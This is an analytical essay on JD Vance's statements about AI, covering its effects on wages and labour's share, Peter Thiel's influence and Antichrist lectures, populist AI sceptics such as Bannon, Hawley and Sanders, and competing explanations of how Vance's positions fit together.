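So far Vance is right that work continues, although some groups are doing worse. In August 2025 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found no noticeable disruption in the labour market as a whole.

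Both studies date from 2025, though, and provide little evidence about far more capable AI. Vance's examples from history don't provide much either, because each of those machines did one kind of task and people could move to tasks it couldn't do. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, AI could learn the new tasks too.

AI can also lower people's pay without putting them out of work. An insurance clerk might earn $50,000 a year. If a program can do the same work for $20,000, her employer has little reason to pay her more than that. She can accept a cut or look for a job that AI does badly, but other clerks will look for those jobs too, which pushes down the pay. This is probably the best way to make sense of "wage slaves", and it explains how Vance can predict both plenty of work and a bad deal for workers.

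The usual measure of how workers as a whole are doing is labour's share of income, which is pay and benefits divided by everything the economy earns. Suppose the economy earns 100 and workers get 50. If AI raises the total to 110 and workers get 52, their pay rises by 4% and everyone else's income by 16%, so labour's share falls from 50% to about 47%. A falling share is therefore evidence that the gains are going disproportionately to owners, but it doesn't show that workers are getting poorer.

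In the United States, labour's share of income peaked around 1970 and has fallen on and off since. That fits Vance's warning, but today's AI can't have caused most of the decline, which began decades before the technology existed. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies.

The early industrial revolution may be the best precedent for both Vance's hopes in 2025 and his worries in 2026. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Technology did raise the value of labour in the long run, as Vance told the investors in Washington, but a weaver who started work in 1800 might have died before wages caught up.

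### What he would do about it

In his March 2025 speech, Vance asked Congress to let companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable income at once, instead of over several years. Congress did so that July in a tax law that passed the Senate with his tie-breaking vote. The change makes servers and robots cheaper for employers, while wages remain subject to payroll tax. In 2020, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that America already taxed labour at 25% or more, compared with about 5% for equipment and software. Employers get the same tax break whether the equipment helps workers by making them more productive or hurts them by replacing them.

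At Samford, Vance offered to work with the new Democratic majority on several measures, including a cap on credit card interest (Inquisitr, *JD Vance blames Republicans, not Trump, for midterm losses in Alabama speech*, 2026).

| Proposal at Samford | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|
| Cap on credit card interest rates | No |
| Tax credit for people who care for family members | No |
| Federal health subsidies paid directly to Americans | Only indirectly |
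| Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children | Only indirectly |
| Free-speech protections for the AI era | Yes |

Paying health subsidies directly to people could give workers some bargaining power. Many Americans get insurance through their employer and hesitate to quit a bad job for fear of losing their coverage. Someone who could afford insurance on his own would find it easier to refuse a pay cut. But the effect depends on how large the subsidies are. The 2025 tax law also cut Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034.

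Trump Accounts come closest to Leo XIII's wish for more owners. The same tax law created them, and the government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, so these children will own a tiny part of the big AI companies. At a return of 7% a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. But families may add up to $5,000 a year, and doing so every year would give a child roughly $170,000 more. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, and they wouldn't help a 45-year-old clerk whose job is disappearing.

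A larger version could instead be a national fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays everyone equally. Alaska has done something similar since 1982, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A national fund would spread the wealth, but it wouldn't give people a say at work or the sense of purpose that Vance worried about at the Silicon Valley dinner.

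### The conservative objection

The speech sharply divided conservatives, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Conservatives react to Vance’s populist speech* (2026), partly because many heard it as the start of a presidential campaign. The Wall Street Journal called it a first step toward a 2028 platform, as quoted in Political Wire's *JD Vance Embraces Economic Populism* (2026). Spiering (2026) read it similarly in The American Conservative's *Vance Fires the First Shot in the War for the ’28 Nomination*. Vance's diagnosis also differs from Trump's. The president has called worries about affordability a "hoax" and given himself an A+ on the economy, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

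The Patriot Post's *Vance’s Alternate Political Vision* (2026) objected that his vision "doesn’t sound very conservative". Good economic arguments support that reaction. Free-market conservatives care whether the poor are getting richer, not how far ahead the rich are, and they expect growth to help the poor more than redistribution can. They also have a strong argument against the cap on credit card interest, because a bank that can't charge a risky borrower more will often refuse to lend to him, and he may turn to a worse lender. Subsidies can push up the price of whatever they pay for, including health insurance.

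The libertarian commentator Robby Soave praised Vance in The Hill for understanding why the economy isn't working for all Americans, according to a summary in RealClearPolitics' *Bravo* (2026).

The best reply to the objection is that growth has helped ordinary people mainly through their wages, because employers needed them and they could ask for a share. If AI makes employers need them much less, the economy could grow quickly while many people gained little, and a conservative who trusts growth would have to explain how its benefits would reach them. This answers the claim that inequality shouldn't concern conservatives, but it doesn't support the card cap, whose merits don't depend on AI. It does support wider ownership of companies, an old conservative cause, on a scale far beyond $1,000 a child.

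## Thiel's circle and the populists who distrust AI

The conservatives who quarrelled over Vance's Samford speech argued mostly about economics. On AI, two groups in Trump's coalition, Peter Thiel's circle and the populist AI sceptics, want nearly opposite things, and each has some reason to see Vance as an ally. Thiel, an investor, gave Vance a job, backed his firm and paid for much of his first campaign. Thiel fears that worry about new technology will end in tyranny. The populists want the government to restrain AI and the companies that make it. They include Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. In March 2025 Vance told technology investors that he belonged to both camps.

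Critics often argue that Vance says what Thiel thinks because Thiel paid for his career. The payments are on record, but showing that Vance got his views from Thiel also requires evidence that the two men's ideas match and that Vance didn't get his ideas elsewhere.

### A job, a firm and a campaign

Vance first heard Thiel speak in 2011, as a student at Yale Law School. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He told the students that ambitious people were fighting over a shrinking number of prestigious jobs because technology had stopped producing enough real progress. Vance later called the talk the most significant moment of his time at the school. Fortune (2024) reported that, in an essay for a Catholic journal, he credited Thiel with steering him away from corporate law and called him "a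 good friend". Welch adds that Thiel and the French thinker René Girard, who held that people learn what to want by copying each other, helped bring Vance back to Christianity. The influence Vance has described was on his career and faith, not on AI policy.

Vance's first job as an investor was at Mithril Capital, a firm Thiel had founded. He stayed about two years and in 2017 joined Revolution, AOL co-founder Steve Case's firm, where he helped run a $150 million fund for start-ups, according to Fortune (2024). He then started his own firm in Ohio, Narya Capital, which had raised $93 million by January 2020. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists its backers as Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Salon (2021) called Thiel a top backer, though his exact share is unclear. Despite Schmidt's backing, Vance later wanted to break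 up Google.

Vance left Narya in 2022, according to his partner at the firm. Fortune (2024) found that Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, still listed Narya as an "affiliate" in its regulatory filings in December 2024. The word describes a link between the two firms, and we can't tell from it whether Vance was still making money from Narya.

Thiel's largest payments were political. In early 2021 he gave $10 million to Protect Ohio Values, a super PAC formed that February to support Vance if he ran for the Senate. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with the candidate. The Daily Beast reported that the family of the hedge fund manager Robert Mercer, which had links to Bannon, also gave a "significant" amount, so the two camps had some patrons in common. Thiel's total reached $15 million, the most anyone had given to a single Senate race. *Libertarian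 tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance* (Munn, 2025) dates all of it to 2022, but Thiel gave two-thirds of it in 2021. He also went with Vance to meet Trump at Mar-a-Lago that year. Trump endorsed Vance in April 2022, and Vance won a crowded primary with about 32% of the vote.

Without Thiel, Vance might well not be vice president, but that doesn't mean Thiel controls his opinions. In Vance's Senate general election, a group tied to the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, spent more than $30 million to help him, about twice what Thiel gave. Vance then spent much of his time in the Senate fighting McConnell over military aid to Ukraine. Thiel has a stronger claim on Vance's loyalty than McConnell does, because he took the risk first and had known Vance for a decade. *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*, which appears to be a Washington Post report reprinted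 by Reader Supported News, quotes someone familiar with Thiel's thinking who called Vance "a generational bet". The quote is evidence of Thiel's hopes for Vance, but it doesn't show whether Vance fulfilled them.

### Thiel's friends in the government

In 2019 Vance and Thiel also "convened" the first meeting of the Rockbridge Network, a group of conservative donors, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon rips Donald Trump Jr.’s business partner for defending the “aristocracy”*, which cites a Washington Post profile of the group.

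David Sacks worked with Thiel at PayPal, and in the 1990s they wrote a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford. He advised Trump on AI, and he chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to the National Catholic Reporter. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco and was reportedly among those who urged Trump to pick Vance the next month. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital.

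Sacks and Kratsios both signed the administration's AI plan of July 2025, while Vance has no documented part in writing it. If Thiel's ideas have reached AI policy, they could have done so through these two men without Vance's help, so it may be a mistake to trace the policy from Thiel through Vance.

Thiel's old colleagues also disagree among themselves. Elon Musk, another PayPal veteran, responded favourably in September 2026 to Dario Amodei's call to slow down, while Sacks had treated the latest warnings as a coordinated operation. Andreessen is the Narya investor most clearly identified with building AI as fast as possible. In January 2026 a White House correspondent told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them had united against Andreessen, who led the one that wanted to accelerate (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses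 White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*).

### Stagnation and the Antichrist

Thiel has argued for well over a decade that progress outside computing slowed badly after about 1970. Airliners fly no faster than they did then, for example, and America nearly stopped building nuclear power stations. He thinks when an economy stops growing, each group can gain only at another's expense, and politics turns vicious. AI interests him mainly as an exception to the slowdown. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat that he expected AI to matter about as much as the internet, which is far less than Amodei or the AI Futures Project expects.

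Thiel has connected this view to the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world shortly before it ends. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he agreed that the prophecy was still valid or at least useful, and that Christians had forgotten their duty to watch for the signs. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and recordings leaked. The AP reported that he gave four more in Rome in 2026, and that the Catholic universities first associated with them denied any official involvement. That July he published an essay about the Rome lectures in which he said he had expected the Church to ignore him, according to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026).

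His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI might destroy civilisation, so people have some reason to be afraid.
2. One country can't remove such a danger alone, because others would carry on.
3. Frightened people will therefore accept a world government strong enough to stop dangerous science everywhere.
4. Nobody could flee from that government or defeat it from outside, so it could become the worst tyranny in history.

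In Thiel's account, the Antichrist takes power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety from it. In the San Francisco lectures, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the sort of person he meant. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Thiel once helped fund his research institute.

The third step is the weakest, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2019. He suggested that if technology ever made mass destruction easy for individuals, preventing it might require very intensive policing and some form of global governance. How much government this takes depends on how many people could do the damage. Training a frontier model currently takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford, so governments could inspect those companies, and make treaties about them, without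 watching everyone else. Thiel's fear would become more realistic if small groups could one day train dangerous models cheaply.

He also says less about how tyranny could arise without regulation. A company or government that built superintelligence first and kept control of it might gain the inescapable power he fears from a world state. When Douthat asked Thiel whether his investments might be building the Antichrist's tools, he replied that he obviously didn't think so. Fortune (2026) notes that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies and that Palantir's government contracts depend on minimal oversight. If, as Vance says, we should be suspicious when AI companies ask for rules, we should also be suspicious of an AI investor who compares the rule-makers to the Antichrist. Still, Thiel was complaining about stagnation long before the current AI boom, so his theory is probably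 more than a cover for his investments.

Some Christians object to the theology. The Episcopal priest Kevin Deal called Thiel's warnings "heretical" and said that the Antichrist of the Bible is a foil to Christ, not a tool for spreading fear, according to The Week's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ obsession*. Another objection is practical, since someone who thinks a testing requirement is a step toward the Antichrist will find it hard to negotiate the test's details. Reason (2025) reported that Thiel offered no "systematic formula" for resisting and told his audience to think for themselves.

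### "A communist technology"

According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Vance told Steven Bartlett in June 2026 that an unnamed friend had called AI "fundamentally a communist technology". Thiel is the obvious candidate, because he said at a Stanford debate in January 2018 that cryptocurrency was libertarian and AI was communist. But the line became well known in Silicon Valley, and another of Vance's friends there could have repeated it to him.

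Thiel used the line to make a point about centralisation. He described AI as needing huge collections of data and computers, which suit a central authority that wants to run an economy, while cryptocurrency lets people trade without one. Vance used the line to talk about surveillance, which he feared from corporations as well as governments.

Vance's version is more awkward for Thiel's own business, Palantir, which sells software that helps governments combine scattered records about people. The administration uses it to find migrants to deport. If Vance took the warning about surveillance seriously, he would have to ask what limits apply to a friend's company and to a policy he supports.

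### The Antichrist among us

On his podcast in September 2026, Bryce Crawford asked Vance about the "end times". Vance said he was unsure whether they had come but would be "not shocked if the Antichrist was walking among us", Axios reported. He then spoke of the "spiritual dark energy" he felt around some AI companies.

Vance saw dark signs at the companies that build AI, whereas Thiel looks for the Antichrist among people who want to stop it. Few other investors or politicians discuss AI and the Antichrist together, so Vance may have got the idea from Thiel, but if he did, he almost reversed it.

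Vance could also have learned to talk about the Antichrist elsewhere. He grew up in an evangelical household that watched preachers on television, and Crawford had invited an answer about the end of the world. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 39% of American adults believed they were living in the end times. That audience would find it fairly ordinary for a Christian politician to say he wouldn't be surprised by the Antichrist.

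Without mentioning the Antichrist, Vance sounded much more like Thiel that same month on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. His complaint that AI companies wanted "a one-world governance structure" is close to the third step in Thiel's argument. But American conservatives have warned about one-world government for generations. The televangelist Pat Robertson published a bestseller on the theme in 1991, when Vance was seven. Nobody outside their conversations can say whether Vance took the idea from Thiel, from Sacks or from the religious culture he grew up in.

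### Where Vance and Thiel part

In the leaked lectures, Thiel worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would clash more often. He feared a "caesaropapist fusion", meaning a union of political and religious power. He said he had urged Vance to ignore the Pope on moral questions and simply pray for him, according to Letters from Leo's *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*.

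Vance has publicly rejected that advice. In his June 2026 conversation with Douthat, he mentioned people who say that Catholics can just ignore the Pope, and added, "I've never taken that attitude." In his book *Communion*, he complains that too many American Catholics don't show the papacy proper deference. In practice, he keeps some distance from the Pope. He told Douthat that the Pope's job is to preach and a vice president's is to balance competing interests, and he defended a war that Leo opposed. He also hasn't taken up Leo's call for laws on AI. Thiel would be unlikely to object to that, even if Vance has different reasons for it.

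Thiel and Vance differ more on economics. Thiel argued in a 2014 essay headlined "Competition Is for Losers" that monopolies can afford to invent things while competing firms struggle to survive. Vance wants to break up Google, and in September 2026 he named competition as one of the forces that should keep AI companies careful. Both men dislike Google, though. In 2019 Thiel said the FBI and CIA should investigate its work in China, which he called seemingly treasonous.

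Vance also sounds nothing like a libertarian on labour. In the Bartlett interview, he said an individual worker could never bargain with "Dario from Anthropic", and that labour unions were "a very important model" for the age of AI. He doubted that the government could let AI companies pile up trillions of dollars and tax the money back later. He preferred to give workers bargaining power from the start, which he called "predistribution", but admitted he hadn't worked out how. He said Trump liked the idea of the government taking a stake in AI companies, but Vance didn't clearly endorse it himself.

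Munn hears Thiel in Vance's speeches on national decline. Both men do blame technological stagnation, and Vance heard Thiel make that argument at Yale, so this is the best case of an idea that probably passed from one to the other. But Vance also blames cheap foreign labour, which he said in a March 2025 speech had made companies lazy about inventing things. That argument matters a great deal to his politics, and Bannon could have made it too.

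### What the populists want

*6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (The Daily Signal, 2025) describes how Hawley and others attacked the "techno right" at the September 2025 meeting in Washington. Earlier meetings had mostly discussed technology in terms of censorship and economic power. This time nearly half the panels were about technology, and some speakers warned that more AI development would be "civilizational suicide", according to a Verge report reposted by Techyes. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "betrayers of our species". He also told Palantir's chief technology officer, a panelist, that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism.

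Hawley turned his complaints into bills, each with a Democratic partner. In autumn 2025 he introduced these three:

- With Richard Blumenthal, he proposed that developers of the most advanced models must submit them to testing by the Energy Department before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.
- With Dick Durbin, he proposed to treat AI systems as products under federal law, so that people they injure could sue the makers.
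- Again with Blumenthal, he proposed to ban AI companions for children.

The last two bills address product liability and teenagers' attachment to chatbots, both of which Vance has talked about. There is no record of him endorsing either bill. The liability bill would help settle whether software counts as a product, which matters to his case for relying on existing law. The testing bill is harder to fit with his views because it would require a kind of approval before release, though only for companies rich enough to train the most advanced models.

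Bannon wants to go further than Hawley's bills. He has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which grew out of a secret meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The Verge's Nguyen describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives who hadn't known who else was coming. The declaration, released in March, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers* reports that Bannon has also joined progressive Democrats in seeking restrictions on data centres.

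Bannon's reasons are partly about jobs. He told The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, that AI would soon take the entry-level office and technology jobs that people in their twenties usually do, and that he admired what the Luddites had tried to do. He is one of the fiercest critics of China's government, but he says "the oligarchs" use the Chinese threat to demand enormous sums of public money and protection from antitrust law. Vance suspects AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that help them, while Bannon suspects them of exaggerating the Chinese threat to avoid rules and get subsidies. Both could be right, since a company can raise different fears with different audiences.

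Many Republican voters share some of this alarm. Reich (2026), a former labour secretary who welcomes the revolt, cites figures showing that more than 60% of Americans, and 60% of Trump's supporters, think AI could destroy humanity. About 70% of Americans oppose data centres, according to the same figures. But people can believe AI could destroy humanity without thinking it likely or letting it decide their vote.

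### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September 2026, the day after Vance's "Trojan horse" remark and Trump's "hoax" posts, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington organised by Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men thought Washington was moving too slowly.

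Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and called Trump's ignorance of the subject embarrassing. He had already announced a bill with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

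Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. The party would get no chips, smuggled or otherwise, and no stolen technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

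In effect, each man was answering the question Vance had put to Douthat in Rome, about what happens if America pauses and China doesn't. Sanders would try to get China to stop by agreement, which requires inspections good enough to catch cheating. Bannon would try to make China unable to compete, so that America could regulate its own companies without fear of losing the race. His plan doesn't require China's agreement, but it does require export controls that work, and Chinese companies have already built strong models despite the existing controls. It also requires the president's support, and in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The two plans also conflict, because China would be harder to persuade to sign a treaty while the American government was trying to cripple its AI industry.

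| | Binding new rules on AI | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Testing before release, liability, no AI companions for children | End American cooperation with it on AI |
| Bannon | Ban superintelligence, restrict data centres | Cut it off from American chips and technology |
| Sanders | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until rules exist | Negotiate a treaty to pause |
| Vance | Try competition and existing liability law first | Stay ahead of it |

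### What Bannon says of Vance

According to the Verge report, Vance had "tried to serve as a bridge" between the technology investors and the populists before the conference of September 2025. That November, on his programme *War Room*, Bannon warned him to choose between them. He addressed "anybody in that administration, JD, Marco", referring to Vance and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. He then said "they're owned by the tech bros" and by "David Sacks and this crowd", according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon says Trump will be “gone” after the 2028 presidential election* (2025). He was speaking quickly and left a sentence unfinished, so "they" could mean Vance and Rubio or the administration in general. He added that anyone in the White House who didn't stand up to the technology investors was "part of the problem".

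If Bannon did mean Vance, "owned" goes beyond the evidence. Thiel's payments are real, but they ended years ago, and Bannon offered no example of Vance changing a position on AI to please Sacks. Bannon had a stronger case earlier that month, when he attacked the "aristocracy" that Rockbridge's defenders were promoting, since Vance had helped bring that group together. He could object that a few rich donors were choosing the movement's leaders without guessing at anyone's private influence.

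In April 2026 an interviewer asked Bannon whether Vance was the heir to Trump's movement. "MAGA has President Trump," he answered, and said he wanted a third term for Trump, which the Constitution forbids. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Dumps on Vance as Trump’s Heir* (2026) treated this as a snub. It probably was one, but Bannon had been promoting a third term for some time, so he would have had to avoid naming any heir. He didn't mention AI, so we can't tell from his answer whether Vance's views on the technology had lost him Bannon's support.

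## Four explanations of how his statements fit together

Steve Bannon suspects that technology investors own people in the administration, which would explain why Vance warns about AI but opposes most rules for it. Others variously think that he has a consistent doctrine, wants votes, is attacking companies he dislikes, or is hiding his worry about AI out of loyalty to Trump. Several of these explanations could be true at once, since a politician can believe something and also notice that it wins votes.

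### Two kinds of consistency

A person's claims are logically consistent if they can all be true together. They are practically consistent with his behaviour if he acts as someone who believed them would act. A doctor who tells patients that smoking kills and smokes a pack a day hasn't contradicted himself, but his behaviour doesn't fit what he says.

Most of Vance's claims about AI are consistent with each other. AI can leave people with plenty of work but a bad deal, and hackers can be a real danger even if a robot uprising is absurd. He comes closest to contradicting himself on whether to fear AI. In June 2026 he said that AI surveillance scared him a lot, and in September, according to Sunil, he said that Americans "should not be scared". But someone can fear one use of AI and still think the country can cope with the technology as a whole.

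In June, Vance also called AI executives' gloomy predictions a form of marketing. In September, he relayed the view that Dario Amodei's predictions were "not cynical". Vance might consider Amodei an exception, or he might have changed his mind. He told the All-In podcast that he had read everything Amodei had said "over the past couple of weeks", according to Times of Oman.

Vague claims rarely contradict each other, so logical consistency is an easy test to pass. Practical consistency is harder to judge because a vice president has few powers and does much of his work in private. But Vance chooses what to praise, criticise and ask Congress for. Some of his advice also conflicts in practice, since he has told companies to stop building "Frankenstein" but told reporters that America must stay ahead of China.

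In the table below, the last column is a rough judgement of whether each message would mostly alarm or reassure a listener about AI.

| Date | Audience | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Foreign leaders and executives | Safety worries must not hold AI back | Reassuring |
| March 2025 | Technology investors | AI will make workers more valuable | Reassuring |
| May 2025 | New York Times podcast | Hacking and chatbots worry him, and he is unsure about a pause | Alarming |
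| April 2026 | Technology executives, in private | AI could help hackers attack small-town hospitals and banks | Alarming |
| May 2026 | Air force graduates | Humans must make life-and-death decisions | Mixed |
| June 2026 | Business podcast | AI surveillance is frightening, and workers need bargaining power | Alarming |
| Reported 2 September 2026 | Christian podcast | Some AI companies give off "dark energy" | Alarming |
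| 14 September 2026 | Reporters | Companies' requests for rules resemble a Trojan horse | Reassuring |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | All-In, hosted by technology investors | Anyone building Frankenstein should stop | Mixed |
| 29 September 2026 | Reporters, after lunch with AI executives | Machines will not take over | Reassuring |
| 1 December 2026 | Christian university | AI could create wage slaves, and its makers push their politics | Alarming |

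### A doctrine about power

Three days after the Paris speech, Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America’s AI Doctrine*, described a strategy of leading in AI, resisting excessive regulation and protecting free expression. He attributed it to the whole administration. Vivian Salama's article in The Atlantic, published in June 2026, gave Vance a doctrine of his own in its title. His statements support a version that goes roughly like this:

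1. AI is most dangerous when a few people control it, or when China does.
2. Safety rules help the few companies that can afford to comply, and they give officials power over what AI may say.
3. The same rules slow America down while China continues.
4. Such rules therefore make the main dangers worse.

On this view, Vance opposes safety rules because he takes AI's dangers seriously. The doctrine connects his support for open models and his wish to break up Google with his fears about social scoring and wage slavery. He also held much of this doctrine before he had to defend anyone else's policy. Welch found concern about China and distrust of Big Tech in Vance's record in 2024.

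After the Rome interview, City Journal argued that Vance was consistent in a more limited way. It praised him for welcoming AI that makes workers more productive while being wary of people's dependence on chatbots, a position it thought fitted both economic history and conservative values. That explains his comments about truck drivers and lonely teenagers, but not why he opposes safety rules.

If Vance holds the doctrine about power, he should give different audiences much the same message, and to some extent he does. He has warned senators, foreign leaders and reporters that big companies want rules for their own benefit. He should also object to concentrated power when his own side gains from it, but his record fits this less well. In September he praised the administration's cooperation with the largest AI companies. He is not known to have objected when the commerce secretary decided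 which Anthropic models could go back online, although this gave one official a lot of power.

Hacking is an even harder case for the doctrine, because spreading a model that can break into hospitals makes people safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The doctrine also has little to do with his discomfort at a burial ceremony for an AI model or his view that asking AI for marital advice is "kind of satanic".

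The second step can also be challenged. In *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, Mannes agreed with Vance that leading companies ask for regulation to lock in their dominance, but added that good regulation can stop them from locking it in. If Mannes is right, someone who fears concentrated power should strongly favor certain rules. The argument would then be about what the rules contain, which Vance has mostly avoided discussing.

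### Words for voters, policy for donors

Galbraith treats Vance's scepticism about AI as an act aimed at the 2028 election. *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension*, a harsher critique from the right published in Chronicles, claims that Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen have "identical views on AI" and that Vance has been only "marginally better at hiding them". In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) criticises the whole coalition, arguing that Big Tech controls it and has deceived social conservatives.

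A Republican candidate has an obvious motive for such an act. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that supports the AI industry, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had written a bill on AI safety standards. He was far from leading his race, and the attack helped his campaign. A politician who saw this might want the industry's money without looking like its candidate.

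If this explanation is right, voters should hear warnings and investors should hear reassurance. That happened in March 2025, when Vance told the investors in Washington that he suspected most of them were "of like mind", according to the text at The American Presidency Project. His speech at Samford also fits. But he gave one of his most specific warnings to executives on a private call. On a podcast hosted by technology investors, he told AI companies to stop building Frankenstein, and he reassured the public through reporters two days before the press reported that remark. The podcast is weaker evidence against this explanation than the call, because its hosts had just dismissed the companies' warnings and may have enjoyed hearing him scold the companies.

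Vance has also lost support among donors because of his economic views. In July 2026 he quarrelled publicly with the Club for Growth, a free-market group whose super PAC planned to spend $175 million on the midterms. Salon noted that the group had spent heavily against him in his 2022 Senate primary. In *JD Vance Adopts Democratic Rhetoric on Wealth Inequality*, written after the Samford speech, Rothman (2026) thought such talk would make it harder for Vance to win the nomination. Rothman dislikes Vance's economics but gives him "credit for honesty", because Vance supported a higher minimum wage and action against big business long before the speech.

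Vance could be miscalculating, or looking past the primary to the general election. The donors who matter to this explanation are also technology investors, who may care much more about AI rules than about credit cards. And warnings about AI seem to do Vance little harm with his main opponents in the party. Axios' *Pre-Trump GOP is coming for Vance* (2026) sorted them into pro-Israel conservatives, traditional Republicans and Rupert Murdoch's media empire, none of which formed around AI.

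A subtler version of the explanation fits the record better. Semafor's *Why it's still JD Vance* compares him to Barack Obama, who once described himself as a blank screen on which people of very different politics projected their own views. Populists, business-minded conservatives and suburban moderates can all see what they like in Vance. A politician with this strategy wouldn't need to tell each audience something different, because he could name dangers that almost everyone dislikes and avoid any choice that would lose him a group. Vance has avoided such choices on legislation, with no documented position on Hawley's AI bills or on the three frontier AI proposals in Congress.

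This version is hard to disprove because its supporters can treat any strong statement as an appeal to one group and any vague one as an attempt to keep every group's support. They should at least say what would change their minds. One obvious example would be Vance endorsing a safety bill that AI investors opposed, especially before it became popular.

His caution has also left an opening for rivals. A Republican operative said they had been looking for a 2028 candidate to take up the anti-AI cause and outflank Vance early, according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* Vance might have gained votes by taking up the cause himself, but he would have had to defy Trump and many investors, so the fact that he hasn't is only weak evidence of his sincerity.

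### Quarrels with particular companies

Another possibility is that Vance cares less about the technology than about who makes it. He called Google one of the most dangerous companies in the world after its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. At Samford he complained about the progressive makers of leading models and suggested that Elon Musk might be the exception, although Musk's chatbot had also promoted political claims. Vance might worry much less if the same models came from companies with politics closer to his.

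Conservatives have several political complaints about Anthropic in particular. The Daily Wire's *Liberal Foundation Called Out By JD Vance Has Stake In AI Company* reported that the Ford Foundation owned part of the company. That week Vance had accused the foundation of sowing political division, and officials were angry that Anthropic restricted how they could use its models. The Daily Wire connected the foundation to the company, but its article is not evidence that Vance did, and a shareholder's politics don't determine whether a model is dangerous.

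Other people in the administration have gone much further against Anthropic than Vance has. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a March 2026 interview in The New York Times, one speaker said the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company. The speaker thought this could endanger Anthropic's survival and doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to do it. Vance has no documented role in that threat.

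In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In his reply, Amodei quoted Vance to show that he shared the vice president's wish for AI to do good (Fortune, 2025). Amodei had a strong motive to find common ground, but he could hardly have quoted Vance this way if Vance had been attacking the company as openly as Sacks was.

If a dislike of progressive companies fully explained Vance's statements, he would criticise left-leaning companies and spare friendly ones for the same behaviour. He did spare Musk at Samford. But TheWrap listed Musk among the executives on the April call about hacking, and Vance spoke well of Amodei's motives in September. He has also named dangers that have little to do with any company's politics, such as software that decides whom to kill. Such a dislike explains his choice of examples better than it explains his worry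 about teenagers who talk to chatbots.

### Worry held back by loyalty

Semafor's article on Trump and AI makes the best case that Vance's job restrains him. It argues that, on his own, Vance might have combined Trump's pro-business politics with more care for working people, but that a vice president "doesn't get to have much independence from his boss". Applied to AI safety, this would mean that Vance is more worried than he can admit while Trump calls such worries a hoax.

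If so, he should sound more alarmed in private than in public. The April call fits this, since the executives heard a more urgent warning than the public did that month. His September remarks fit too. On the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, he told reporters that AI had risks but is not known to have contradicted the president.

Loyalty may have kept Vance from talking about some dangers, but it probably didn't lead him to oppose safety rules or to believe that they would benefit big companies. Before Trump chose him as running mate, he had already warned the Senate about companies that asked for regulation. He was a leading contender by then, so he may have been thinking of Trump, but his campaign against Google began in 2021.

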